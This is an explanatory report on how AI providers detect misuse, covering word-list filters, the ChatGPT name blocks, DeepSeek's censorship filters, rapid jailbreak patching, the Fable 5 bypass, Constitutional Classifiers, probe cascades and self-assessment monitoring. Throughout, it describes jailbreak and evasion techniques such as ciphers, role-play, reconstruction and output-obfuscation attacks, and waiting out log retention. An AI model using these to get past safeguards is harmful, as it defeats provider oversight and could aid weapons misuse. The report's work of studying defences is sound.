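Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread over several sessions and accounts, so analysing each exchange and immediately discarding it is not enough. Beginning with Fable 5, the company therefore kept data for 30 days. Many business customers did not want Anthropic to keep records, and some had zero data retention agreements, under which the company stores none of their conversations. Banks, hospitals and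 law firms, among others, found the 30-day retention hard to reconcile with their own rules.

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic announced in September 2026, is a compromise that lets customers store the records in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as stolen login details or attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. The customer's own staff review the flags, so no Anthropic employee has to read anything. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that security experts from large banks spent months considering who would hold the data and when a human could look at it. The system entered public beta in November (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting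 AI Misuse*).

This arrangement suits a company whose employee has gone rogue or whose password has leaked, because the company wants to know. It is less suitable if the customer is the attacker, since the flag then goes to the attacker. Anthropic gives no error rates in its announcement and does not explain whether the system can connect activity across different customers.

### Privacy, storage and delay

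Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor as a surveillance mechanism, and they found that it wrongly flags some conversations. When the agent refused at the first harmful step, and so did no harm, monitors that judged its actions still flagged between 28% and 48% of the conversations with most of the models they tried. In a deployed system, those flags could lead to a blocked account or a stranger reading the conversation.

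The records also create a privacy risk. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles, and a filter that doesn't store these exchanges cannot leak them later. A provider that keeps them has to decide who may search them and when to delete them. Deleting them sooner reduces the privacy risk, but an attacker who knows that records are deleted after 30 days can wait that long between requests. Customers who store the records themselves under Anthropic's scheme also pay their cloud provider for storage and data transfers.

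Searching a long history before each answer would keep users waiting, as Liao and colleagues note. A provider can avoid the wait by running the analysis afterwards, but by then the user has the answers. Some delay in detection is unavoidable because the evidence consists of the answers themselves. If a checklist has four components and the system flags an account at three, the user already has three of them. Flagging at two would catch the attacker sooner, but would also flag many more people who needed two of those components for ordinary reasons.

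Even complete records at one company would not cover both models in the pairs that Jones and colleagues studied. The provider of the capable model receives only the harmless part of the work. The other part can run on an open-weight model on the attacker's own computer, where nobody logs it.

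## Word lists and patches for reported failures

Users and researchers keep finding harmful answers that a filter let through and harmless ones that it blocked, so the company has to keep repairing the filter. The quickest repair is to add a word or phrase to a list. Messaging apps and search engines used such lists long before chatbots existed, and many chatbot companies still run them alongside classifiers.

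### Building a word list

A rule-based filter checks each text against conditions that people write by hand and blocks the text if any condition applies. A condition can be a banned word, a combination of words, or a pattern, such as sixteen digits in groups of four, which would catch most credit card numbers.

The hard part is choosing the words. Fei, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *EGS*, describe a filter for chatbots that teach schoolchildren. They collected about 20,000 suspicious terms, but blocking every request that contained one of them would have stopped a lot of ordinary schoolwork. They therefore gave each term a score:

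score = ((a + 1) / (b + 1)) / ((c + 1) / (d + 1))

Here a and b count the harmful examples with and without the term, and c and d do the same for harmless examples. Adding 1 prevents division by zero. Suppose there are 1,000 examples of each kind. If "credit card theft" appears in 40 harmful examples and 1 harmless one, its score is about 21. If "kill" appears in 60 harmful examples and 45 harmless ones, its score is about 1.3, because people also use the word in many harmless ways.

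The team got the best results by starting with the top-scoring 5% of terms. Experts then removed terms that caused too many mistakes and added some the scoring had missed, which left 350 terms that block a request outright. For the other terms, a classifier checks the context first. This list screens pupils' requests, but a provider could build one for answers the same way.

Word lists take little computing power to build and run. *FLAME* (2025) describes a filter that checks for banned sequences of up to three words, after reducing each word to its dictionary form so that "cheats" and "cheated" both count as "cheat". A language model helps write the list, and the whole process takes a few hours on one ordinary processor.

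A rule also gives the same result every time. If a customer complains about a blocked answer, the company can find the rule responsible, delete it and know exactly what will change. A classifier has no single rule to delete, and retraining it can change its decisions on unrelated texts.

### A banned word and a banned idea

Suppose a homework chatbot must not help pupils cheat in exams, and its filter blocks any answer containing the word "cheat". The filter will block "In the second act, the brothers cheat their uncle out of his farm", which is a false positive. It will pass "Write the dates on the inside of your water bottle's label before the exam", which is a false negative. Adding "label" to the list would stop that tip, but it would also block answers about recycling that mention labels, and it would still miss tips about hiding notes elsewhere.

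Both mistakes occur with real lists. Fei and colleagues give the example of a pupil who wants to "kill" all "zombie child processes", which are finished programs that a computer still lists as running. Phrases such as "hate speech" scored high in their data but also appear in civics questions, such as how hate speech differs from free speech.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) audited four filters that developers use to clean training data. One, a list from Shutterstock, removes any text containing one of its sexual terms, whatever the context. Earlier research cited in the paper found that such lists also remove harmless writing by sex educators and queer people. All four filters let through 2,948 sentences that a classifier flagged for toxicity or for how they represented people, problems that three of the filters were meant to catch. These were only about 1% of the sentences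 that no filter flagged, and the classifier may be wrong about some of them.

Swear words are a common cause of false positives. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) tested AutoMod, which screens chat messages on the streaming site Twitch. On one dataset, nearly 73% of the harmless messages that AutoMod blocked contained profanity. The researchers suspect that AutoMod relies too heavily on swear words as a sign of hate. However, profanity was common in that dataset, so some of the blocked messages would have contained it anyway.

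### Names that ChatGPT could not write

In late November 2024, people noticed that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) attributes this to a hard-coded filter that stopped the model's output before it reached the user. The user got an error message and the conversation ended. The names Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza had the same effect. Developers who used OpenAI's models through its programming interface did not have this problem, so the block was part of the chat product.

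The list probably began as a patch. Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely claimed he went to prison for bribery, when he was a whistleblower. In April 2023 OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements, and by the middle of that year ChatGPT was ending conversations when his name came up. ChatGPT had also invented a sexual harassment scandal involving Turley, a law professor. OpenAI told *The Guardian* that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake. By early December OpenAI had lifted that block but left others in place, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*.

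The filter was good at matching exact strings. 404 Media found that the error appeared even when a user typed the name backwards and asked ChatGPT to reverse it. Since the request didn't contain the name, the filter must have caught it in the answer. But IFLScience found that ChatGPT could write "David Meyer", which didn't match because it differs from "David Mayer" by one letter.

Blocking names was a crude way to prevent false claims. The filter blocked every true statement that named Hood, but it would have missed a false story that identified him only by his job. It also affected other people with the same names. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who wants to sort a class list that includes a David Mayer.

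The block also let strangers interrupt other people's conversations. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, showed that an image with the name in barely legible type could end a ChatGPT session, and the user might never find out why.

### Answers that DeepSeek's app deleted

Filtering an answer is harder when the app displays it while the model is still writing. In January 2025, Fortune (2025) described how the Chinese company DeepSeek's app began to type an answer about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, then deleted it and displayed a stock message. The German broadcaster DW got an answer about Taiwan's status that vanished seconds after it appeared, when a quick reader would already have read it.

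In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek and four other services in March 2025. They wrote 80 politically sensitive questions in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, submitted each version to every service five times, and recorded the data that the services sent to the browser. All five services filtered both requests and answers. On DeepSeek and Qwen, the blocked answers that reached the user's computer were on average nearly as long as complete ones, though only an error message remained on the screen.

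The input filters behaved like fixed word lists. On four of the services, any question that triggered the filter in one run triggered it in all five. Each of these questions contained a combination of keywords that triggered the filter even without the rest of the question. Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao blocked the same questions in both Chinese scripts but a largely different set in English, which suggests that the companies had to write separate lists for each language.

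The output filters were much less consistent. Of 349 questions whose answers a service blocked at least once, only 29 had them blocked every time. Results could vary even if the rules stayed the same, because the model writes a new answer each time, which may or may not include a listed name. DeepSeek reliably blocked its answer to "Who is the leader of China?", since the answer includes the name Xi Jinping.

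By changing the wording, the researchers eventually got relevant answers to all the questions the output filters had blocked. These filters exist for political censorship, but a list of banned words meant to stop harmful instructions would have the same weaknesses.

### One string, one technique or a whole family

Maintaining a filter is a cycle in which somebody reports a failure, the company adds a rule or a training example, and somebody else finds a variant. How soon the next variant appears depends partly on how much the patch covers.

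Suppose that a pupil gets the answers to a test by asking the homework chatbot for a short play in which a teacher reads them aloud. The company could patch this in three ways:

| The patch covers | What it blocks | What still gets through | Harmless requests at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One string | The pupil's exact request | The same request with one word changed | Almost none |
| One technique | Test answers in the dialogue of a play | Test answers in a poem | Plays set in classrooms |
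| A family of techniques | Test answers in any kind of fiction | Test answers in a cipher | Stories and poems that teach facts |

A hand-written rule can easily block one string. Blocking a technique or a family usually takes a classifier, which may miss techniques that were not in its training data. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) tested this with the classifier LlamaGuard-8B. The classifier blocked 72% of 100 plainly worded harmful prompts, but substantially fewer when the researchers disguised the same prompts with three techniques it had not seen in training.

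Patching a classifier by hand is slow. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen et al., 2026) describes the old routine at Sangfor, a Chinese technology company that sells a safety filter. One team found a new attack, analysts assessed it, other staff labelled fresh examples, and engineers retrained the classifier. Each round took a few days to two weeks, so the company could handle only three or four new threats a month, while new variants appeared daily.

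### Learning from one example of each attack

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how much a company could learn from a handful of reported jailbreaks. They chose six techniques, including requests written in a cipher and conversations that approach a forbidden subject gradually. For each technique, they gave the defences one or more successful examples, and a language model then wrote 1,000 imitations that applied the technique to other harmful requests.

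The team compared five defences that used these imitations. In the first, a language model wrote text patterns that matched the attacks but as few harmless requests as possible. The second retrained an existing classifier, Llama Guard 2. The third trained a simpler classifier on embeddings, the fourth gave Llama Guard examples of similar past attacks, and the fifth added a protective instruction to each prompt. The team then tested the defences on new attacks that used the same techniques and on unseen variants, such as a different cipher.

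After retraining on one example of each technique, the classifier reduced the success rate of known techniques by 99.6% and of unseen variants by 93.6%, averaged over three language models. The text patterns cut the success rate of known techniques by a factor of more than 15 but were considerably less effective against the variants.

When the classifier trained only on the original examples, attacks of both kinds still succeeded about 12% of the time. Training with 1,000 imitations per technique reduced this to about 1.3%. The classifier refused hardly any more harmless requests than before, but it had trained on requests from the same collection the researchers used for this test, which probably helped.

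The variants were a fairly easy test because the researchers designed them in advance. A real attacker could study the patched filter and look for its weaknesses, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge. All five defences also worked on the request, mainly to avoid delaying the answer. They relied on the company recognising harmful answers after users had received them. Peng and colleagues therefore recommend rapid patching mainly where each failure does little damage, and warn against relying on it alone where a single answer could cause substantial harm.

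### Filters that retrain themselves

Later systems automate more of the patching cycle. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a filter that gathers jailbreaks from the web and adds the attacks it missed to its stored knowledge. After 90 adversarial prompts, it detected 80% of attacks on average. The filter in *DARWIN* (2026) trains continuously against a program that develops new attacks, and it caught 95.0% of unsafe examples on average across nine benchmarks. That figure doesn't count false positives, so a filter that blocked everything would score 100%.

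Ming and colleagues report evidence from a commercial product. Since April 2026, Sangfor's staff have spent about two hours on each new threat, confirming it and collecting at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless. For a new harmful subject such as help with gambling, the harmless half includes texts that discourage gambling, so that the filter doesn't block the whole subject. The system keeps every example that the current filter classifies wrongly or with low confidence, discards many of the easy ones, and retrains the filter.

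An update takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. Over two months, the system fixed 14 of 15 new threats. To count as fixed, a threat generally had to reach an F1 score of at least 95 out of 100, without any earlier threat's score falling by more than five points. The threat it failed to fix was an attack in a language with little training text, which the models writing the examples also handled badly.

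Old patches did little to help the same system against a new disguise. Before any updates, Sangfor's filter had an F1 score of 58 on requests disguised as mathematical notation. Five updates for other threats raised this only to 69. The sixth update targeted this disguise, which someone first had to notice, and raised the score to 97. The filter then scored 92 on another research group's version of the attack, so it had learned to recognise the technique and not just Sangfor's own examples.

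Automatic discovery is still unreliable. AdaptiveGuard retrains when a prompt looks unlike its training data. When Ming and colleagues tried it on two kinds of misinformation, the texts looked so ordinary that it never retrained. Sangfor still has people confirm each threat, partly so that attackers can't corrupt the filter with misleading examples.

A patch can also reduce false positives. Sangfor's original filter blocked 67% of harmless role-play requests in one test, and after the role-play update it blocked under 2%.

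### Fable 5's withdrawal and return

Anthropic's most prominent patch increased false positives. On 9 June 2026, the company released Claude Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but much stricter safeguards. Only a small group of trusted partners could use Mythos 5, for defensive cybersecurity. Within days of the release, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's top investors (Fortune, 2026), found a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards.

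With Amazon's method, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. After the US government learned of the report, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on 12 June that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. A person familiar with the company told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw its newest model.

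Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued to officials that the bypass was narrow. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, thought the government's response was far out of proportion to what the report contained, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all found the vulnerabilities described in Amazon's report, and every model tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration. If these results are right, the bypass gave attackers little that they couldn't already get elsewhere. Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, but Moussouris's reading of the report supports it. The comparison covers only the tasks that Amazon tried, so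 someone might still be able to extend the method to tasks that the weaker models can't do.

Anthropic nevertheless worked with the government on a new classifier to block the behaviour. On 26 June, officials let some US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. The government lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

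Anthropic reports that the new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic didn't publish how many more. Some increase was likely, because people look for flaws in code both to fix them and to exploit them.

Blocked requests fall back to Opus 4.8, one of the models that found the same vulnerabilities, so the patch may make little difference for these tasks. Both an attacker and a programmer whom the classifier wrongly flags could still get help from Opus 4.8.

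### What "over 99%" leaves open

The 99% figure concerns one reported technique, so it can't be used to estimate how often the classifier would stop a variant or a different attack. In the experiment by Peng and colleagues, the best defence reduced the attack success rate to 0.4% of its original level for known techniques, but only to 6.4% for variants.

Even a 1% failure rate can matter to someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be:

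1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63, or 63%

"Over 99%" could also mean 99.9%, which would make the result about 10%. Readers of a press release could easily overlook the difference between a 1% and a 0.1% failure rate, but it matters a lot to a persistent attacker.

Real attempts aren't independent. Attackers learn from failed attempts and may lose their accounts. A classifier also normally gives identical text the same score, so repeating a blocked request word for word may achieve nothing unless the model's answer changes. The filter's failures may also be concentrated in a few wordings or tasks, so an attacker who finds one of those could succeed almost every time, while another could fail 100 times in a row. The true chance could be well above or below 63%.

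Anthropic says the information people still obtain through jailbreaks is too vague to help an attacker. The company expects people to find more jailbreaks and now collects reports of them through HackerOne, a service for reporting security flaws.

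## Classifiers trained to recognise harmful answers

Companies retrain classifiers to fix reported failures, as in the experiment by Peng and colleagues, but they can also train one before anyone reports a failure. Anthropic runs several classifiers at once, each to detect a particular type of harm. Some are ordinary Claude models with written instructions, and others are versions of Claude with extra training for the task.

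### From a written policy to a threshold

Developers start with a policy that describes what the classifier should block. It should also describe what to allow, because many of the hardest cases are near the boundary between the two. A policy for the homework chatbot might forbid answers to a test that pupils are currently taking but allow worked solutions to last year's paper.

Anthropic's cybersecurity rules for its Fable models separate prohibited uses, such as attacks on the internet's routing system, from high-risk dual-use ones, such as gaining extra privileges on a computer, which security professionals do in authorised tests. Defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques too, but Anthropic prohibits them because they can do a lot of damage and often appear in real attacks. More training data wouldn't settle whether to prohibit a technique that defenders also use, because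 that depends on which mistakes the company would rather make.

The developers then need examples of what to block and what to allow. Real conversations are the most realistic source, but harmful ones are rare and often private, and there are none yet for a new kind of harm. Language models can write synthetic examples instead. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic does this. They call their policy a constitution, and it lists categories of harmful and harmless content in ordinary language. The one for chemical weapons permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals. The team turned its constitution into training data in five steps:

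1. A language model with no training to refuse wrote requests covering the categories in the constitution.
2. The same model wrote harmful and harmless answers to each request, and another model removed accidental refusals.
3. The team multiplied the examples by paraphrasing them, translating them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. A model invented further attacks from descriptions of jailbreak techniques.
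5. The team added harmless text from contractors, so that the classifier would also learn what ordinary use looks like.

Training adjusts a language model until its scores are close to 1 for examples labelled harmful and close to 0 for those labelled harmless. In Anthropic's tests, classifiers generally caught more jailbreaks when they were larger, had more training data, or were trained on examples rewritten in more ways.

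The last step is to set the threshold. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for their input and output classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. One limit was 0.5 percentage points of extra false positives on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real exchanges with chatbots.

Training a classifier on examples written by a model helps it recognise reworded harmful content, because the training data contains each forbidden idea in many forms. It also helps the classifier cover new subjects, since developers can add a rule and generate examples before any user has asked about them. But if the model writing the examples misunderstands a rule, the classifier will learn the same misunderstanding. Dual-use requests also remain difficult to classify.

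### Scoring an answer while it streams

A classifier that scores finished answers is fairly simple to train, because each label describes exactly the text the classifier reads. A streaming classifier needs a score after every token, but developers usually have only one label for the whole answer.

Sharma and colleagues trained their output classifier to estimate, from the tokens so far, whether the complete answer will be harmful. The system stops the answer as soon as a score exceeds the threshold. Suppose that the threshold is 0.8 and the scores at five points in an answer are 0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.3. The answer stops at the fourth point, so the low score at the fifth makes no difference. The highest score so far therefore determines whether the user receives the rest:

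p_t = max(s₁, s₂, …, s_t)

Here s₁ to s_t are the scores at each token up to token t. Training the classifier on p_t matches how the filter works in use, but it can be unstable because only the highest-scoring token then affects how the classifier is adjusted. Training therefore started with the individual scores and gradually switched to the maximum.

The rest of the software also has to stop an answer promptly once the classifier flags it. During a test of Anthropic's prototype, a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer, which made it seem that one participant had found a universal jailbreak.

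### Testing the first Constitutional Classifiers

For that test, Anthropic invited 405 people through HackerOne to attack Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had a classifier on its inputs and another on its outputs. Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, preferably with a single universal jailbreak. The company offered up to $15,000 for each successful report. About 183 people actively took part over two months. Sharma and colleagues estimate that together they spent 4,720 hours on the attacks, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417.

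An automatic grader counted an answer as a success if it scored at least half as high as answers from a model without safeguards. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, though nine succeeded on more than six. Under a stricter standard that required about as much detail as the model without safeguards gave, the best participant succeeded on six questions across all their reports combined.

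Even some of the successes were weaker than they looked. Some participants reworded the questions until they were nearly harmless, and others obtained very long answers that scored points because of their length. The researchers concluded that the grading was easier to defeat than the classifiers.

They also used the results in a rough model of a project with many steps, in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets partial information. With ten steps, the chance of ten detailed answers would be:

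0.6^10 ≈ 0.006, or 0.6%

This calculation assumes that success at one step doesn't affect the next. In practice, a technique that works once will often work again on a similar question, so the true chance could be much higher. Partial information may also be enough for someone who already knows the subject.

The prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, which made it too strict for ordinary use. A filter that blocks so much should be hard to get past, so the test is weak evidence of how well a usable version would resist attack.

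Anthropic then built a more practical version around a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and added many more harmless categories to the constitution. This version covered only chemical weapons. The team tested it on automatically generated jailbreaks, including some that used techniques missing from the training data. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, 86% of these jailbreaks succeeded against Claude without the classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them.

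The classifiers increased refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000, which could be due to chance. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. A similar version that covered all four kinds of weapon had a false-positive rate of about 1.74%, so widening the policy seems to produce more false positives. The chemical-weapons version also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

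The team also replayed a sample of prompts from the prototype test to separate the contributions of the input and output classifiers. With Claude's trained refusals alone, about 14% of the attacks succeeded. Adding an input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. The output classifier therefore stopped about three quarters of the attacks that had got past the refusals and the input classifier.

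### The public challenge of February 2025

Anthropic put the chemical-weapons version online from 3 to 10 February 2025 and invited anyone to try to break it by getting it to answer eight questions. The 339 participants had more than 300,000 exchanges with it, which Anthropic estimates took about 3,700 hours.

Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants had done so by the end. Anthropic judged that one had found a universal jailbreak and another had come close. It paid the four winners $55,000 in total. The most successful approaches included ciphers, role-play and replacing the names of dangerous substances with harmless words.

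The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have retrained them and investigated accounts that repeatedly triggered them. But a real attacker can work for longer than a week and has no reason to report what they find.

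The universal jailbreak also shows that the 4.4% figure is a poor guide to how well the best attack works. Most attempts can fail even when one method works on every question, and once somebody has found that method, other people can reuse it.

### Reading the request and the answer together

The first Constitutional Classifiers had a weakness because the output classifier read the answer without the request. Suppose a pupil hides the questions from a live test in a long story and asks the homework chatbot to reply with a shopping list, in which apples stand for option A and bread for option B. An input classifier may overlook the scattered questions, and the output classifier then receives only "apples, bread, bread, apples", which looks like a shopping list. If it also read the request, it could match each item to a question.

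In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found two groups of real attacks that work along these lines. Reconstruction attacks split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces for the model to put together. Output obfuscation attacks get the model to disguise its answer, sometimes so thoroughly that nobody could understand it without seeing the request.

Such disguises also make the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of the questions correctly on a test of advanced science, but only 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. The difference between the two attacks suggests that someone could find a disguise that lowers accuracy by less.

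Anthropic's solution is an exchange classifier, which scores the request, then keeps scoring the request and answer together as the model writes. It may recognise a code that the request describes, as Glukhov and colleagues conceded. It also helps with reconstruction attacks, because the pieces often come together only once the model starts to answer.

To compare the old and new designs, Anthropic again paid people to attack them, this time with eight questions about weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gave. Testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in about 695,000 attempts against the old design, which used separate classifiers, and 2 in about 226,000 against the new exchange classifier. Four of the attacks on the separate classifiers worked on all eight questions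 and took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find.

The exchange classifier took about 50% more compute to run than the earlier pair of classifiers, because a larger model had to process the answers as well as the requests. It also processes only one conversation at a time, so it offers little protection when someone splits a harmful request across several conversations.

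### A cheap first stage inside the model

Nearly all traffic is harmless, so running a compute-intensive classifier on everything is wasteful. A cascade avoids most of the waste by checking everything with a lighter classifier and sending only suspicious cases to a better one. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea back to a 2001 system for detecting objects in images, which quickly rejected most of the image areas that contained nothing of interest.

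A false positive in the first stage does little harm, because it only triggers a second check. In the first cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, about 10% of the traffic went on to the second stage. The first classifier cost a third as much to run as the second on the same traffic, but it accounted for about 77% of the total cost because it processed all the traffic. Making the first stage cheaper was therefore the obvious next step.

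They replaced it with an activation probe. As a language model processes a token, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, which it uses to choose the next token. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

z_t = w · a_t + b

Here a_t is the list of activations at token t, w is the list of weights, and b is a constant. Training sets w and b. The higher z_t is, the more likely the exchange is to be harmful. The model already produces the activations, so the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 calculations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

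The probe has the same labelling problem as other streaming classifiers. Suppose that two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph, and only one of them goes on to give dangerous details. If every token counted equally in training, the probe would learn to give the shared paragraph a probability of about 0.5, because half of the examples that begin with it are harmful. The team therefore gave each token a share of the training signal that depends on its score:

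share_t = e^(z_t) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_T))

If an answer had three tokens with scores of −3, −2 and 4, the third would receive about 99.7% of the training signal. The probe can therefore score the harmless opening as harmless without a large penalty, but training heavily penalises a confident mistake on a harmless answer. The scores in this formula are averages over 16 tokens, so one odd token is less likely to cause a false alarm.

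When the probe's score is high enough, the system calls a separate classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 and combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. The combination did better than either alone in a test on about 7,000 earlier attacks. It also did better than two separate classifiers together, apparently because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. For each pair, the team chose the weights that worked best on the same test data, which probably makes these results look slightly better than they should.

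| Design tested by Cunningham and colleagues | Computing cost (first design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade starting with a probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

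The saving in computing power is the clearest gain. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system uses about 1% of the computing power needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 version on an older model.

The evidence that the final system resists attack better than the others is weaker. If it had been as vulnerable as the first design, testers would have found three or four high-risk vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, but they would still have found one or none about one time in nine by chance. The designs also protected different models, and the target questions changed between tests. Testers found 8 vulnerabilities in about 993,000 attempts on the three newer designs combined, less than half the rate for the first. This supports reading the request and the answer together, but it doesn't show which of the three designs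 is the most robust.

None of the paid testers found a universal jailbreak for either cascade, but expert testers outside the bounty programme found some for the first, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

Anthropic's post gives the final system's refusal rate on harmless queries as 0.05%, an 87% drop from the 0.38-point increase measured in 2025. Compared with the 0.073% in the table, the drop is about a third, and the two intermediate designs flagged even less traffic. The 0.05% comes from a month of real traffic in which the system only recorded what it would have blocked. It includes any flagged requests that were actually harmful, so the rate of wrongful blocks should be somewhat lower.

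A probe takes little computation to run, but only someone with access to a model's activations can use one, and developers have to train a new probe for each model because activations differ between models. Anthropic's probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than its separate classifiers did. Anthropic argues that attackers will find it harder to manipulate activations than answers. This is plausible, but the final test found too few vulnerabilities to establish it.

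### Policies that a classifier reads as it works

The Constitutional Classifiers learn their policy during training, so changing the policy requires generating new examples and retraining. Another design, used by OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model released in October 2025, gives the classifier the policy together with the text. The operator writes the policy, and the model reasons about whether the text breaks it before giving a verdict. If a school decided to let its homework chatbot help with old exam papers, it could edit one sentence of the policy and use the new version immediately.

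As with CourtGuard, a poetry site and a children's game can use the same classifier with different rules. The written reasoning can also help staff find out why the classifier blocked something, although it may not reflect what determined the verdict.

The main disadvantages of a classifier that reads a written policy, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, are speed and cost, because it has to process the policy and write out its reasoning for each text. Its performance also depends on how clearly the policy is written, and it may not have been trained on attacks aimed at that policy. Sharma and colleagues compared their trained classifiers with general Claude models that were given written instructions and, in some cases, 32 examples. The trained classifiers stopped more jailbreaks, caused fewer additional refusals and cost less to run. That comparison is from early 2025 and used models without special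 training in applying policies, so the gap may be smaller for gpt-oss-safeguard. It still suggests that a company with a stable policy and determined attackers should train a dedicated classifier.

### Guard models that anyone can download

Many developers can't afford to build a classifier, so they use an open guard model that someone else has trained and published. Meta released the first Llama Guard in December 2023. Given a list of harm categories and a request or answer, it outputs either "safe" or "unsafe" followed by the categories that apply. Its score is the probability it assigns to the word "unsafe".

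Later guard models have added features that the first lacked, such as HaloGuard 2.0's token-by-token scores. Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen team, also has a streaming version. It uses a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context. Operators can block or allow this content, which handles some of the disagreement over borderline cases without a new model.

Open guard models make filtering affordable, but their users inherit the developer's definitions of harm and the gaps in the developer's training data. An attacker can also download the model and test different wordings in private, without risking an account ban. Operators can make this testing less useful by training the model further on their own examples and keeping the new version secret.

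### How OpenAI screens for biology

OpenAI also uses a cascade for dangerous biology. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's description of the first stage as a fast classifier that determines whether the content concerns biology. If it does, a classifier that uses more compute examines it. The first stage of Anthropic's cascade instead checks for signs of a jailbreak.

A topic is easier to define than harm, since people usually agree on whether a text is about biology. The first stage can therefore be small and still accurate on plainly worded text. But it sends even students' biology homework to the second stage, so it saves less computation on a service that many scientists use. People who can disguise the topic may also get past it. Anthropic's probe should escalate fewer ordinary biology questions, but its first-pass task is harder.

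### Models that assess their own conversations

Anthropic has also tried having Claude assess its own conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds a short instruction after each of Claude's answers, asking it to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude then writes a compact report for Anthropic, stating whether the request may be harmful, the kind of harm involved, its priority for human review, and whether Claude refused. The report ends with a one-sentence explanation.

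This takes little extra computation because the KV cache still holds the results of processing the conversation, so Claude only has to process the instruction and write a few tokens. A Chinese news article based on Anthropic's post, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), puts the extra computation at under 2%. It adds that users don't see the assessments, which also stay out of the rest of the conversation.

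Claude learned to write these reports from examples written by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which had read the full safety rules. A second round of training rewarded reports that had the correct format and agreed with the stronger model on points such as the type of harm and the priority.

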